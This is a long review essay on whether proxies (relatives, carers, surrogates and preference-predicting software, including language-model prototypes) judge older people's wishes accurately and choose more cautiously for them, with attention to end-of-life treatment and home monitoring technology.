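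A little algebra shows when projection produces a bias. Suppose a daughter's prediction is a weighted average of her own wish and her mother's real wish, with weight w on her own. Over many pairs, the average error is

b = w × (daughters' average wish for themselves − mothers' average wish for themselves)

If proxies and primary users want the same on average, b is zero and projection only adds noise. If daughters' average acceptance of monitoring for themselves is 6 out of 10, mothers' is 4, and w is one half, the daughters' predictions will average 1 point too high. So projection shifts predictions toward safety only when proxies, as a group, want more protection for themselves than the primary users do. A survey team can check this by asking proxies what they would want for themselves.

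### Does talking about it help?

The obvious remedy is for patients to tell their relatives what they want. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) tested this in a randomized trial of 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates they had picked, of whom 62% were spouses and 29% were children. An advance directive is a document stating a person's wishes about future treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses.

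One group of surrogates made their predictions without a directive. The other four groups first read a directive the patient had completed, covering either specific scenarios or general values, and half of these surrogates also discussed it with the patient. None of the four approaches significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment.

In pairs where the patient had no earlier directive, discussion did make surrogates seem to understand the patient better and feel more comfortable. The trial therefore suggests that a conversation can raise confidence without raising accuracy, which is a concern for anyone who collects proxy answers. A daughter who says "we've talked about this, I know what she wants" may be sincere but no more accurate than if they had never talked.

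Some evidence suggests that discussion does improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Ditto's trial is much larger, and its randomization rules out the explanation that families who talk were more alike to begin with. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which the only effect of discussion was to make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know.

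Conversations may work better for everyday matters, where relatives may already have seen the person make similar choices. A daughter may well have watched her mother unplug a baby monitor or refuse a stairlift, while few people have seen their mother on a ventilator. None of these studies tested predictions about everyday matters.

### Do relatives choose too much treatment?

Families are commonly thought to want everything done, and a trial in intensive care gives this view some support. Researchers gave surrogates of patients on prolonged life support a web-based decision aid, which suggested a treatment goal based on what each surrogate reported about the patient's values. According to I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019), nearly all the surrogates chose a more aggressive goal than the aid suggested.

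This suggests that surrogates overrode values they had described themselves, though the software may have translated those values badly into treatment goals. A family may also reasonably hope for a recovery that a general statement of values doesn't cover. The patients couldn't say whether the surrogates' choices or the software's goals better matched what they wanted.

Surrogates may also choose less treatment than the patient would want, particularly in dementia. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) gave descriptions of hospital patients to a nationally representative sample, randomly varying the patient's cognitive impairment, gender and advance planning. Respondents were much less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment if the patient had dementia. A more recent study, described in Psychiatric News' *Personal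 Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), suggests that surrogates' own values and their assumptions about quality of life with dementia affect these recommendations.

Proxies tend to rate life with dementia lower than the people living with it do, so a relative who wants to spare someone suffering could refuse a treatment the person would want. The vignettes alone don't show that this happens, because many people would themselves refuse treatment if they had dementia.

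Choosing more treatment is a shift toward safety in the sense that the surrogate gives more weight to preventing death, and perhaps to avoiding a decision that can't be undone. But resuscitation can also leave a person in pain or dependent on machines, and doctors often use "conservative" to mean less treatment. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a test of treatment advice from four language models, uses a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), so a surrogate who wants everything done would count as less cautious. We can also infer little from a preference for CPR about whether someone should live under observation. Overtreatment is therefore at most weak evidence for the claim about safety and control, and undertreatment is equally weak evidence against it.

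How surrogates understand their job is more relevant. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences. These surrogates were in effect applying the best-interests standard, regardless of what the instructions say. Relatives who apply that standard would choose more control whenever they think it is good for the person. Surrogates may also choose differently for other people than they would for themselves, which is a separate effect from mispredicting.

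### How accurate could anyone be?

No surrogate can always be right if patients change their answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If 30% of yes-or-no answers changed when researchers asked again, a surrogate who matched every first answer would match only 70% of the second answers.

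If those are real changes of mind, a daughter who knows her mother's answer perfectly today will match the later answer only 70% of the time. But people may also have a settled preference and sometimes give an answer that doesn't fit it. If that happens with probability e, two answers from the same person agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

Setting this equal to 0.70 gives an e of about 0.18, so someone who knew the settled preference would match any one answer about 82% of the time. Surrogates, at 68%, are almost as accurate as anyone could be on the first reading, but 14 points below that 82% on the second.

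Both figures are probably too pessimistic, because a patient who changed only one answer out of ten would count among the 30%. Real changes of mind also matter less in a study that asks both people at about the same time than in a decision made years after their last conversation. Still, the ceiling applies to any predictor, human or machine, which is a reason to ask people again while they can answer.

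### Predicting with statistics and language models

If the most common answer predicts a patient's choice about as well as a relative does, the most common answer among people like the patient might do better. This is the idea behind the Patient Preference Predictor, which the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their background, health, attitudes and choices in imagined illnesses. A statistical model would then estimate how likely an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics is to want a treatment. Rid and Wendler expected the predictor to be at least as accurate as surrogates for an average person, according to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026).

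In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to build the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. It predicts whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model was 70.6% accurate.

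That result has the same baseline problem as the 68%. If 65% of the participants wanted CPR, always answering yes would be right 65% of the time. The comparison may also be unfair to the partners. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, puts the partners' accuracy at around 58% and mentions that many of them answered "I don't know". If those answers counted as errors, the partners would have scored higher had they been made to choose. The hosts also said that demographic facts such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their values did, which weakens the case that the software understands the individual.

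In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a more individual design, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Developers would further train a large language model on one person's emails, blog posts, health records and, ideally, answers to questions about imagined medical choices. If the person lost the capacity to decide, their family or doctors could use the model to predict what the person would have wanted. Earp and colleagues have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

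Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test with a language model in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They built ACPAgent, a prototype based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for advance care planning, in which people discuss and record their wishes for future care. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, entered their values and care goals and then considered five increasingly difficult scenarios. In each scenario, they first decided whether they wanted CPR and then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons.

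Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of the participant's original choice, and the participant then changed their mind. The agent matched the original choice in 56 cases, or about 75%. Always guessing the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, so the agent's lead is only three cases, which is very small, especially with 15 participants.

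The table of decisions also suggests that the agent made its predictions mostly by repeating the participant's previous choice. Sim and colleagues gave it the participant's stated preferences and their responses from the latest round. In 57 of the 60 rounds after the first, its recommendation matched what the participant had chosen for the previous scenario. Always repeating the previous choice would have been right in 43 of those 60 rounds, and the agent was right in 44. Across all five rounds, 13 of its 19 mismatches were recommendations for CPR that the participant had declined, which is roughly what one would expect from repeating old answers as the imagined illness gets worse.

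The study shows that people will engage seriously with software like this, and some participants wanted it to act as an advocate that learns their preferences. The nine changes of mind are a sign of useful reflection, but they are also a warning, because a predictor that persuades people will look accurate if researchers measure agreement after it has given its reasons. Sim and colleagues didn't ask any relatives to make the same predictions, so their results can't show whether the agent would predict better than a relative.

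### Should a predictor correct or replace relatives?

Rid and Wendler proposed three possible roles for the prediction. It could be something for doctors and relatives to discuss, a weak default that holds unless a relative objects, or a strong default that gives way only to a compelling reason. Other writers would go further and let an algorithm decide when a patient has no legally authorized surrogate.

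Accuracy isn't the only reason to use predictors. Deciding for a dying relative is stressful, and some surrogates doubt long afterwards that they chose correctly. Some people also have nobody to choose for them. Six of Sim's 15 participants couldn't name anyone they would trust with the decision.

Funer and Hempeler object that even a very accurate prediction doesn't express the person's will. People who write an advance directive are making a decision, not just leaving evidence about their preferences. This is a good argument for asking people early, and Funer and Hempeler want more effort put into digital tools that help people record their wishes. It is a weaker argument for preferring a relative's guess over a prediction, because the guess doesn't express the patient's will either.

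Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's emails contain a clear statement about life support, the family should read it directly, with its date and context, and doesn't need a personalized patient preference predictor (P4). If the emails contain nothing relevant, the P4 will fall back on patterns from the general population and phrase its guess in the patient's style, which makes it look like the patient's own statement. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds relevant statements, shows them word for word, and leaves the family to weigh them with the doctors.

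A guess that sounds like the patient does seem dangerous, but the dilemma is less convincing when there are many weak clues and no clear statement. A hundred remarks about independence, religion and hospitals might together predict a choice that no single remark could. Marchegiani's design leaves relatives to combine those clues, and relatives tend to project their own wishes. To test whether a model would do better, Earp and colleagues propose asking competent people what they would want, including people close to losing capacity where possible, and comparing the predictions of relatives, P4s and other predictors with the same answers.

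A more accurate predictor could still be unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on those records can't separate mistrust from preference, so it could recommend more treatment for a Black patient partly because earlier patients didn't trust their doctors.

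For now, the evidence better supports using a predictor to question a relative's answer than to overrule it. The best result so far comes from one question about CPR in one country. A model that is right 70% of the time is wrong about as often as relatives are, but a doctor can ask a daughter why she thinks her mother would refuse, and she may remember something her mother said last week.

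## Do people choose more safely for others than for themselves?

A daughter can predict correctly that her mother would refuse a camera and still decide to install one. The studies of surrogate accuracy measured only the prediction. To study the decision, psychologists ask people to make the same risky choice for themselves and for somebody else. On average, people take fewer risks with another person's health and safety than with their own, more risks with another person's love life, and about the same risks with another person's money.

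### Students choosing for their friends

Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, gave 270 undergraduates eight scenarios about physical safety and four about romance. In one scenario, an airline passenger who gets sick easily finds that the person in the next seat has flu. The passenger can sit down anyway or take the trouble to ask for another seat.

The researchers randomly split the students into three groups. One group decided for themselves. Another group named a same-sex friend with similar values, imagined that the friend had asked them to decide, and chose for the friend. The third group also named a friend, but only predicted what the friend would do.

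| Share of choices that were risky | Physical safety | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for themselves | 30.5% | 54.9% |
| Predicting a friend's decision | 32.4% | 53.1% |
| Deciding for a friend | 18.0% | 77.2% |

The students expected their friends to take about the same risks as they would themselves, but chose fewer safety risks and more romantic risks for them. All twelve scenarios showed this pattern, although only four of the eight safety differences were statistically significant on their own. The flu scenario had by far the largest difference and accounts for a third of the total safety gap. The two scenarios closest to home monitoring, installing a burglar alarm and replacing a broken smoke detector, had gaps of only 7 and 5 percentage points, and either gap could be due to chance.

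The flu scenario also shows how such a gap could mislead someone choosing a default setting. When students decided for themselves, 49% took the seat, compared with only 16% when they decided for a friend. An airline that surveyed passengers' friends would conclude that a large majority of passengers wanted to move, when only about half did.

The prediction group lets us work out where the gap comes from. The friends never took part, but they were similar people, so the average for students deciding for themselves is a reasonable estimate of what the friends would have chosen. The gap then splits into two parts:

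choice for friend − friend's own choice = (prediction − friend's own choice) + (choice for friend − prediction)

This gives −12.5 = 1.9 − 14.4 percentage points for safety and 22.3 = −1.8 + 24.1 for romance. In both, the prediction error (the first term on the right) is small and has the opposite sign to the gap, so it cannot explain the gap. Individual students may still have misread their friends, but knowing them better would not have closed the average gap.

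The second experiment asked 312 students about public health emergencies. Half decided for themselves and for a close friend, and the other half predicted what they and the friend would do. In one scenario, bird flu had broken out in their city and could kill as many as 6 million Americans, and the students marked on a line how often they or the friend would wear a protective mask. The other scenarios asked how long to stay away after a radioactive bomb and how often to wash hands in flu season. In all three, the students who decided chose more caution for the friend than for themselves, but those who predicted expected the friend to be less careful than themselves. Misprediction can't explain that result either, because students who acted on such predictions would have chosen less caution for the friend.

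### Social values theory

In 2008, Stone and Allgaier proposed an explanation they called social values theory. It starts from the idea that people approve of taking risks in some situations and avoiding them in others. For example, most students would approve of asking an attractive person to dance, but few would approve of sitting next to someone with flu.

When people choose for themselves, they weigh this approval alongside many other things, such as the bother of changing seats or the fear of being turned down. When they choose for somebody else, they mostly follow the norm for how to choose for a person they care about. Their choices for others therefore shift toward caution or risk, whichever people value in that situation. Their predictions of what a friend will do don't have to shift, because the norm only covers what the friend should do.

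To test this, Stone and colleagues measured the social value separately. They described a person who took a risk and a person who avoided it to 309 other students, and asked which was closer to how they would behave and which was closer to their ideal self. In safety scenarios, the students chose the risk-taker 43.2% of the time for how they would behave and 29.8% of the time for their ideal self. In romantic scenarios, the figures were 33.9% and 63.1%. The students also expected their social group to approve more of caution in safety scenarios and more of risk-taking in romantic ones.

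In the first experiment, the scenarios with the strongest social value tended to show the biggest gaps between choices for oneself and for a friend. The correlation was 0.69 after controlling for the type of scenario, but it rests on only twelve scenarios. The researchers picked the eight safety scenarios because students valued caution in them. That is a fair way to test the theory, but it can't show how often people are more cautious for others in safety decisions generally.

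The ideal-self answers offer a defence of cautious proxies. If the students wish they took fewer risks with their safety, a friend who chooses cautiously for them may serve their values better than they would themselves. This defence holds only if the proxy and the person they speak for have the same ideal. A mother may have thought carefully about the risk of falling and still prefer to live unobserved. If her daughter follows a norm that puts safety first, she gets both her mother's ideal and her mother's choice wrong.

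The theory also probably goes too far in separating decisions from predictions. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions of their preferences?* (2019) reports three experiments with financial and medical choices. Overall, participants' predictions of what another person wanted helped predict what they chose for that person, even though the two differed on average. But participants who took high risks for themselves were unwilling to do so for others, even when they believed the other person felt the same way.

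Some proxies seem to ignore the other person's wishes. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions of their preferences?* cites a study by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic in which family doctors thought their patients were at least as willing to take risks as they were. The doctors still chose more cautiously for their patients than for themselves, and these choices were unrelated to their predictions. In another study, participants made more cautious vaccination decisions for a younger sister in their care than for themselves, whatever the sister wanted.

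### What the pooled studies show

In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) pooled 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They used Hedges' g, a standardized mean difference corrected for small samples. A positive value means people took more risk for others than for themselves.

| Type of decision | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
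|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 15 | −0.267 | −0.430 to −0.105 |
| Interpersonal | 9 | 0.554 | 0.285 to 0.823 |
| Financial | 54 | 0.010 | −0.099 to 0.120 |

Across all the studies, g was 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.109, so people do not, as a general rule, choose more safely for others than for themselves. They may still choose differently for others in some domains, because the medical and interpersonal results point in opposite directions and most of the effect sizes concern money.

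The medical effect is small. If choices follow a bell curve, a randomly picked choice for someone else would be more cautious than a randomly picked choice for oneself about 57% of the time. The safety gap in Stone's first experiment works out to about 0.67 standard deviations, more than twice the medical effect, which is unsurprising given how the scenarios were selected. The interpersonal result is weaker evidence than it looks because all of those studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios. Batteux and colleagues had no separate category for physical safety at home, and no category at all for privacy.

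In medicine, caution for others seems to mean avoiding death, not necessarily avoiding treatment. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney's *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money are at stake?* reviews studies which found that people are more likely to choose a treatment for someone else than for themselves when it prevents a deadly illness, and more likely to refuse one that carries its own risk of death. They may do this even when it reduces the other person's quality of life. This pattern is closer to the suspected bias in AI design than a simple preference for more treatment would be.

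An earlier meta-analysis by Atanasov, which pooled 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants, did find that overall, people choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), the average difference was 0.15 standard deviations. It was 0.33 when losses were possible, and there was no significant difference when people could only gain. Batteux and colleagues also found more caution for others when choices were about losses (g = −0.264) and no significant difference when they were about gains.

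Atanasov also found a larger effect when the chooser and the other person had a reciprocal relationship (0.33, from six effects) than when they didn't (0.11). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), but it would matter a great deal for families if it is real.

The result for losses is not secure either. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2013) reports a large Danish experiment with real money in which people took more risk for others when they could lose. Money may just be different from health. When Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney asked people to choose between hypothetical sure amounts and gambles of up to £1,000,000, the large sums didn't make them more careful for a stranger. Averaged over small and large sums, they chose the gamble 34% of the time for the stranger and 29% for themselves. In a second experiment with smaller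 sums and real bonuses, people took more risk for others when the sums were larger. High stakes alone therefore don't seem to explain the caution in medical decisions.

The most recent experiments found no consistent difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital staff. Participants chose between a safe and a risky plan, either for themselves or for a client or colleague.

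This is good evidence against a general tendency among professionals to choose more safely for others, but weaker evidence about care, because even the hospital staff were deciding about layoffs rather than patients. Each of the three workplace experiments could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.36 standard deviations, so any one could easily have missed an effect as small as the medical average.

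### Why would people be more cautious for others?

Fear of blame is the main alternative to social values theory. Suppose a risk goes wrong with probability p, and the chooser gets blame B if it does and credit C if it doesn't. Apart from any benefit to the other person, the chooser can expect

(1 − p)C − pB

If blame hurts ten times as much as credit pleases, a risk that turns out well nine times in ten has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 for the chooser, who is then slightly better off refusing it. Atanasov's explanation is similar, that choosers try to minimize blame for losses instead of maximizing credit for gains.

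Some experiments support the blame explanation. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment task in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, until the researchers made them accountable for their choices. In another, people took less risk for others when the recipient would learn of their choice. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* (2018) found that people preferred a sure gain more strongly for others than for themselves, but not when both options were uncertain. That fits the explanation, since neither uncertain option would protect the chooser from blame. But the paper also predicted a difference for losses and found none.

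Blame and social norms are hard to separate, because doing what everyone approves of is a good way to avoid blame. Stone and colleagues suggest this, and compare the chooser to a baseball manager who follows conventional strategy. One test would be to have people choose for someone who could never find out who had chosen. If they were still more cautious than when choosing for themselves, fear of that person's blame couldn't fully explain their caution, though they might still expect to feel guilty.

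People may also feel another person's hopes and fears less strongly than their own. This explanation fits the money experiments best. People choosing for themselves usually prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. In *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (2017), both tendencies were weaker when people chose for others, which would be expected if emotion mattered less. However, Mayiwar found no difference in self-reported emotional arousal between participants choosing for themselves and those choosing for others.

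Stone and colleagues found that 23% of students would put up an overly heavy shelf for themselves, but only 11% would do so for a friend. They reject the explanation that people feel less strongly about risks to others. If people dread a falling shelf mainly when it could fall on them, they should be more careful for themselves than for a friend.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because fear isn't the only feeling that could fade when people choose for someone else. A student choosing for a friend also doesn't feel the friend's reluctance to bother the flight attendant or wish to lose weight with diet pills. Choices for friends will be more cautious about safety if feelings like these fade more than fear does, and bolder about romance if the embarrassment of being turned down fades.

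The correlation with social value doesn't show which explanation is right. In the safety scenarios, it came mainly from the difference between actual and ideal selves, and an ideal self wouldn't mind bothering the flight attendant either. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the inconvenience the same and changing only what participants believe other people approve of.

The remaining explanation is that the chooser wants relief from their own worry. The daughter may want a camera just so she can stop wondering whether her mother is all right. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that people who are closer to the person they decide for carry a heavier emotional burden and try harder to avoid regret.

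Worry can't be necessary for the effect, since the students were choosing in imaginary situations and had nothing to worry about afterwards. If worry were a major cause, people should also be more cautious for relatives and friends than for strangers. Batteux and colleagues conclude that they are, in medical decisions, but their estimates don't really support this. The effect was −0.260 for close others and, if anything, larger for strangers, at −0.319. The estimate for strangers is not statistically significant, but it is based on only four effect sizes.

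There is fairly good evidence that choosing for others differs from predicting what they would choose, but much weaker evidence on why. Norms most directly explain the reversal between safety and romance, and blame probably contributes. These experiments have hardly tested relief from worry, which may matter more to carers than to anyone else.

### From students to parents and carers

Parents and doctors make more cautious choices for others in several of the medical studies. Stone and colleagues cite Dore, Stone and Buchanan, who found that parents were more cautious about their adolescent children's health than about their own. So the effect is not limited to students and their friends. But the medical and interpersonal choices in Batteux's meta-analysis were all hypothetical, and participants may have wanted to look responsible. The meta-analysis also gives no separate result for people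 who care for someone with dementia or a disability.

Carers differ from the students in ways that could make them more cautious. If a mother falls, her daughter may face blame from her brothers, and she will have to live with what happened. But the daughter also sees the drawbacks of caution. If her mother hates the camera, the daughter will hear about it every day, whereas Stone's students never had to see a friend put up with the choice they had made.

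The imaginary friends had also asked for help. Stone and colleagues note that this may have encouraged students to speak for society's values, as people often do when a friend wants support in doing the sensible thing. The mother in a monitoring study usually hasn't asked her daughter to decide anything. The students had also chosen friends with values like their own, while a mother's and daughter's values can differ a great deal.

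We also don't know which norm the daughter would follow. She may think that being a good daughter means keeping her mother safe, or that it means not spying on her. Social values theory implies that she will lean toward whichever norm the people around her approve of more. In a family or care service that values independence highly, proxies might even choose more freedom for the primary user than the user would. To learn which way carers lean, researchers would have to ask about monitoring itself.

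These experiments also test only the safety half of the claim about safety and control. In Stone's scenarios, the safe option involves some bother, expense or discomfort, but it never gives someone else the power to watch or overrule the friend. For example, a student may want a friend to change seats on a plane, but that choice doesn't include being told where the friend is sitting.

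## Do family carers want more monitoring than older people do?

One small study asked mothers and their adult children about the same monitoring devices. The children were far more open to cameras than their mothers were, but hardly more open to location tracking. Larger studies asked carers of people with dementia what the person values, and these don't show carers exaggerating how important safety is to that person.

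### Mothers and their adult children

*Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) is based on interviews with 18 women who received meals from Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult sons and daughters. The women lived alone, were 77 on average and had several chronic illnesses. Twelve were on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Berridge interviewed mothers and children separately, so neither had to answer in front of the other.

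She described a location tracker, a set of sensors that record activity in the home, and a web-camera that runs 24 hours a day. People first discussed each device in a story about a fictional older woman called Theresa. The mothers then said what they thought of it for themselves, and the children said what they thought of it for their mothers. The table shows how many mothers and children in the 10 pairs were open to using each device, now or in the future.

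| Device | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web-camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No mother favoured a device that her child opposed, so the differences between the columns mean that one pair disagreed about location tracking, three about sensors and six about cameras. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all six camera disagreements would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶), and all three sensor disagreements 25% of the time. With only ten families, the camera result is the only one that is much more than weak evidence.

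The children's answers also don't reflect how the mothers ranked the technologies. Mothers found sensors more invasive than location tracking, and cameras the most invasive, but the children were about equally open to all three. A design team that surveyed only the children would conclude that a camera is as acceptable as a location tracker.

The children were giving their own view, and some knew their mother would object. "My mother would hate that, and I would love it," one said. Another wanted monitoring as a caregiver but would not want it if they were in their mother's position, so that child can't have been projecting.

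Other children misread their mothers. The three who were already considering a camera all said it would not affect privacy, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy. One daughter said her mother was adaptable and wouldn't mind any of the devices, but her mother had said that sensors would make her feel as if the Gestapo was checking on her.

Mothers and children defined privacy in much the same way, as doing what you like without anyone watching, but they disagreed about how much of it a device would take away. One mother worried that a camera would catch her at the refrigerator when she was supposed to be watching what she ate. Most of the mothers had some concern about the privacy of romantic relationships, including same-sex relationships that a woman might not want her children to know about. A son or daughter might not think of this concern.

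All ten children said their mother would not understand what the devices do, but every mother could explain in her own words what each device collects and who would see it. Seven of the children didn't think it important for their mother to understand fully, and nine were confident that they could get her to agree. "I could get her to do anything I wanted," one said. This makes later acceptance hard to interpret, because a company that counts each installed camera as a satisfied user will include mothers who only gave in to their children.

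Some of the mothers liked the idea that location tracking could bring help if they fell outside or someone tried to harm them, but they were also uneasy about their children knowing where they were. Some of the children had mixed feelings too, including a daughter who said everyone has the right to fail.

The sample was small, with 28 people, 25 of them white, and the older participants were all women. Meals on Wheels invited only clients who seemed cognitively high-functioning, so the result about understanding doesn't extend to women with dementia. Each mother also had to name the child as her main source of support and let the researchers contact that child, which probably selected for families that get on well.

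None of the participants were using the devices. Living with monitoring might have changed their views, but not necessarily in its favour. In a study by Boise and colleagues, cited by Berridge and Wetle, most people accepted monitoring in their homes, but 60% had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns increased over a year of use. Berridge and Wetle also cite a review which concluded that older people will give up some privacy if it lets them stay in their own home. For some of them, the alternative to a sensor may be a care home, which a question about the sensor alone leaves out.

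### What carers think the person values

In 2011, Reamy and colleagues studied a much larger group, interviewing 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and, separately, the relative who was each person's main carer. The questions covered autonomy, control, family, safety and not being a burden. One was about how important it is to the person to spend their own money as they wish. Carers had to say how important each value was to their relative (the proxy-patient perspective), according to WHYY's *Caregivers, those they care for don’t see eye to eye*.

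*Caregivers and their relatives disagree about care given, received* (Medical Xpress, 2011), a university press release, reports that carers underestimated how much their relatives cared about all five values, including safety. This fits poorly with the claim about safety and control, because if carers projected their own concern for safety onto their relatives, they should overestimate how much their relatives care about it.

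The result doesn't refute the claim, though, because what matters in a decision is how safety compares with autonomy. Suppose that people with dementia rate the importance of safety at S and of autonomy at A, and that carers underestimate the two by s and a. The carers' estimate of how much more safety matters is then

(S − s) − (A − a) = (S − A) + (a − s)

Carers who underestimate both values will still lean toward safety if they underestimate autonomy by more.

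*Care Values in Dementia*, an analysis of 228 pairs of carers and people with dementia, suggests that carers don't underestimate the importance of autonomy by much. On a scale from 1 to 3, their estimates were only 0.01 below the ratings that people with dementia gave, a difference that could easily be chance. Carers underestimated the importance of avoiding being a burden and of who helps with care by 0.15 each, and of social activities by 0.11.

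The analysis left out safety because the trials that supplied the data had asked about it in different ways. But the gap for autonomy was only 0.01, so these carers could lean toward safety only if they overestimated the importance of safety or judged it almost exactly right. Reamy's carers underestimated it. This at most suggests that these carers did not lean toward safety, because the two samples are different. Still, the small gap for autonomy is evidence against the idea that carers fail to see how much autonomy matters to the person.

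Families varied widely around these averages. In about a quarter of the 228 pairs, the carer clearly underestimated how important the person's values were to them. These pairs had more strained relationships, and the people with dementia had lower cognitive scores. Steven Zarit, who led Reamy's study, thinks carers come to see people with dementia as unable to make decisions about daily life. Carers who still thought their relative could make these decisions understood the relative's values better.

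Acquiescence may explain some of the gap, if people with dementia called every value very important. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the answers on autonomy matched closely.

People may also mean different things by "safety". A mother who rates it as very important may want company rather than monitoring. In *From the Perspective of People with Dementia*, people felt safe in a homely place with others around to look after one another, while their needs for freedom varied.

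Berridge and Wetle cite *Does it Matter if We Disagree?* (Shelton and colleagues, 2018) for the view that carers who become surrogates give more weight than older adults to physical health and safety, and less to autonomy and relationships. The study's abstract doesn't report this difference, which would directly support the claim that carers want more monitoring than older people do. The main result it reports is that carers' belief that they and the person they cared for wanted different things predicted poor wellbeing better than actual differences in preferences did.

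Shelton's design would work well for studying monitoring. The researchers interviewed 128 pairs and recorded what the person with dementia preferred, what the carer preferred, and what the carer thought the person preferred. With all three answers about a camera, a researcher could tell whether a daughter has misread her mother or is knowingly overruling her. Berridge's interviews contain examples of both. Reamy's study can detect only misreading, so it can't rule out that carers understand a person's wish for independence but overrule it.

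### The carers' case

Family carers often support autonomy at first. In *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, all the carers interviewed said they supported the autonomy of the person with dementia as long as there were no safety risks, incidents or severe behavioural problems. When the person got lost or had a bad fall, or the police became involved, carers began to put safety ahead of the person's wishes.

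In *Safety or Autonomy in Dementia Care at Home*, Moermans, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2020) heard something similar from eight carers, who treated the dilemma between safety and autonomy as a calculated risk. The carers tried to make the home safe by talking to the person about the person's needs and wishes, but took over when they expected something dangerous to happen, and the person often resisted.

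A carer's answer depends on when someone asks. A daughter may oppose a camera in March and want one in April, after her mother falls. She has learned something about the risk, and her mother may not even remember falling, so she isn't necessarily being overprotective. But a survey that recruits carers through a falls clinic will find more support for cameras than one that recruits them through a choir.

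Carers also report problems that the person doesn't. *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia* compared how 916 people with dementia and their live-in partners filled in a checklist of common difficulties. In most couples, the carer reported more difficulties. Carers' totals correlated more strongly with their own ratings of how the person managed day to day than with the person's cognition. Carers may be noticing practical trouble that a memory test misses, although two ratings by the same carer would tend to agree anyway.

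*Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) describes workshops in which carers said they had difficulty persuading older people to accept help, medication or medical devices. One recalled a person who didn't wear their fall-detection necklace much of the time. Older people share some of the carers' fears. Meng and colleagues cite research in which older adults were curious about generative AI but worried about scams and misinformation.

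Relatives sometimes think that professionals respect choice too much. In *A qualitative study of family members’ perspectives regarding decision-making*, families of nursing home residents complained that staff were too afraid to coax people who refused to eat or brush their teeth, which they thought could damage residents' health and dignity. The families may have been defending the resident's lifelong standards or their own.

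Carers also live with the consequences, and people with dementia seem to care more about the effect on carers than the carers themselves do. Butt, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Patient and Care Partner Values when Considering Dementia Treatment Outcomes*, asked 47 people with dementia and 154 care partners to divide 100 points among six possible benefits of a treatment. The median person with dementia gave 16 points to reducing the family caregiver's stress, while the median care partner gave it 10. Care partners gave more points than people with dementia to reducing agitation and combativeness (15.5 against 10). The treatments were hypothetical and did not involve monitoring.

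A mother may therefore accept monitoring for her daughter's sake. One mother in Berridge's study was trying to see it that way when she said perhaps she should feel appreciated. That is a good reason to agree, but only the mother can say whether it is her reason.

### AI systems that bring in the carer

An AI system's software can settle some of these disagreements. Meng and colleagues identified five mechanisms that limit or guide how people with cognitive impairment use generative AI.

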